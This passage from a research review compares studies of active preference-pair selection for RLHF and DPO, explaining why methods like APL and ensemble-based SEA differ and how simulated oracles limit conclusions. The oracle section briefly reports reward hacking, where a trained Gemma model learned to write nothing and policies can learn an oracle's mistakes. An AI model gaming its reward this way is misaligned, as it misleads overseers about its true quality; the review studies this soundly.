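The best-supported explanation for the two studies' different results is that APL is a weaker selection rule than the ensemble methods. Liu and colleagues tested APL and SEA on the same task, with the same starting models and number of queries. At 6.9 billion parameters, SEA did better than online DPO, but APL did not. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, online DPO overtook APL even at 1 billion parameters, which is consistent with APL's poor results under GPT-5. The two studies largely agree about APL, and Oh and colleagues didn't test an ensemble.

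One plausible reason for APL's weakness is how it selects pairs. Oh and colleagues describe it as uncertainty-based, but its second step picks the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, whose winners the policy predicts most confidently. A label on such a pair is very useful if the prediction is wrong, but nearly useless otherwise. APL also lacks the reward model that lets SEA and Asghari and colleagues' algorithm reuse the information in each label.

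Work on other selection rules also suggests that the choice of rule matters. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that how a learner estimates uncertainty and how it uses that estimate to explore were both critical to their results. In *ActiveDPO*, Lin et al. (2026) propose a rule for DPO that accounts for the model being trained, and report that it outperforms existing methods across several models and datasets. Oh and colleagues list their use of a single selection rule as a limitation.

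Different baselines explain much of the contrast between "more than 10 times" and "none". Asghari and colleagues' headline figure comes from comparing an online method with an offline one, so it would be large even if exploration added little. The other two studies compare exploration with online DPO, which already benefits from fresh responses. Because those two share a baseline, it can't explain why they reached different conclusions.

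A varied set of prompts could give a selection rule more to choose from, and Asghari and colleagues used the most varied set. But variety isn't necessary, since Liu and colleagues found a substantial saving on a single task. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, APL did worse than random selection on general instructions with four of the five judges, even though these prompts are probably the most varied of their three sets.

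Variety may even hurt APL, because its entropy estimate favours prompts with long answers. Summaries of Reddit posts differ less in length, which may be one reason APL did better on them, though neither study tested this.

Oh and colleagues used about a fifth as many labels as Liu and colleagues, but the timing of APL's gains suggests that this was not too few for selection to help. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, APL was ahead early and fell behind later, so a short run should have favoured it.

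Another possibility is that random selection left little room for improvement. That could explain the results with DeBERTa as the judge, where several win rates were above 95%, but it can't explain those with GPT-5 on general instructions, where random selection won only 53% to 58% of comparisons and APL still did worse.

**Starting models.** Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models learn so much in pre-training that almost any pair of their responses is informative enough. Some of the data fit this explanation. APL's advantage in the Pythia experiments disappeared as the models grew, and the Pythia models are weaker than the ones Oh and colleagues used.

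Other results fit it less well. SEA kept its advantage at 6.9 billion parameters. The exploring version of Asghari and colleagues' algorithm beat plain online RLHF on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, which is larger than any model in Oh and colleagues' tests. SEA and AERO also beat online DPO on AlpacaEval in Singhal and colleagues' single runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. And APL lost to random selection on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model under all three GPT-5 judges, though the two should have tied if random pairs were good enough.

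Strong starting models may still reduce how much any rule can improve results. Oh and colleagues leave open what would happen with models of 70 billion parameters or more, and no model in the three studies had more than 9 billion.

The choices of rule and baseline therefore explain most of the disagreement. A direct test would add an ensemble-based rule to Oh and colleagues' experiments, keeping the same judges and using random selection as the control.

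### Simulated oracles

None of the three studies collected human labels during training. Their oracles were reward models or language models, and in most experiments the same oracle labelled the training pairs and scored the trained policy.

Using the same oracle to supply training preferences and score the results hides one kind of failure. A learner that needs fewer queries to learn the oracle's preferences may also need fewer to learn its mistakes, and both raise its score. In an extreme case, the Gemma model learned to write nothing, and only the benchmarks and a look at its answers revealed that training had gone wrong. Asghari and colleagues show a few sample answers, including a mathematics problem that the exploring version solved and the offline version didn't, but neither they nor Liu and colleagues report a benchmark of general ability.

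Independent scoring gives a more mixed picture. In Singhal and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter experiments, AERO's lead over online DPO on AlpacaEval disappeared on Arena-Hard.

Simulated oracles can also give more informative labels than humans do. Suppose the rewards of two summaries differ by 0.2. Liu and colleagues' reward-model oracle always picks the better summary, so a single label identifies it. An oracle that follows the Bradley-Terry formula picks it only 55% of the time, and a learner would need about 270 labels for a 95% chance that the majority is right. Methods that seek out disputed pairs gain the most from a noiseless oracle, because it labels even close pairs reliably. GPT-4o-mini's less regular judgments may partly explain why the ranking of the older methods changed.

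Asghari and colleagues' simulator is more realistic in this respect, because it draws each choice at random and was trained on real human feedback. But its choices follow exactly the formula that the learner assumes, and each response has a single fixed reward. Real annotators disagree with each other, overlook details and sometimes have preferences that no single score can represent. A learner that uses an ensemble of reward models can mistake such disagreement for uncertainty that more data would resolve, and keep requesting labels that don't resolve it.

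Liu and colleagues tried to allow for some of this complexity by giving the learner a 0.4-billion-parameter reward model, much smaller than the 8-billion-parameter oracle. This makes the oracle harder to imitate without making it inconsistent.

The time a person needs to label a pair may also depend on which pair the learner chooses, but all three studies count every query equally. Asghari and colleagues' most disputed pairs include a pair of long explanations that reach the same conclusion by different reasoning, and a person would probably need more time to compare those than two one-word answers. A method that halves the number of labels saves no annotation time if each label takes twice as long.

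For these reasons, the measured savings apply to simulated preferences. The Weekly Salt similarly accepts the efficiency gain within Asghari and colleagues' simulator but treats the paper as weaker evidence about real annotators. With human annotators, the savings could be smaller or larger than the measured 2 to 5 times, or 10 times. Measuring them would require two online runs that differ only in how they choose pairs, with one group of people labeling the pairs and another judging the results.
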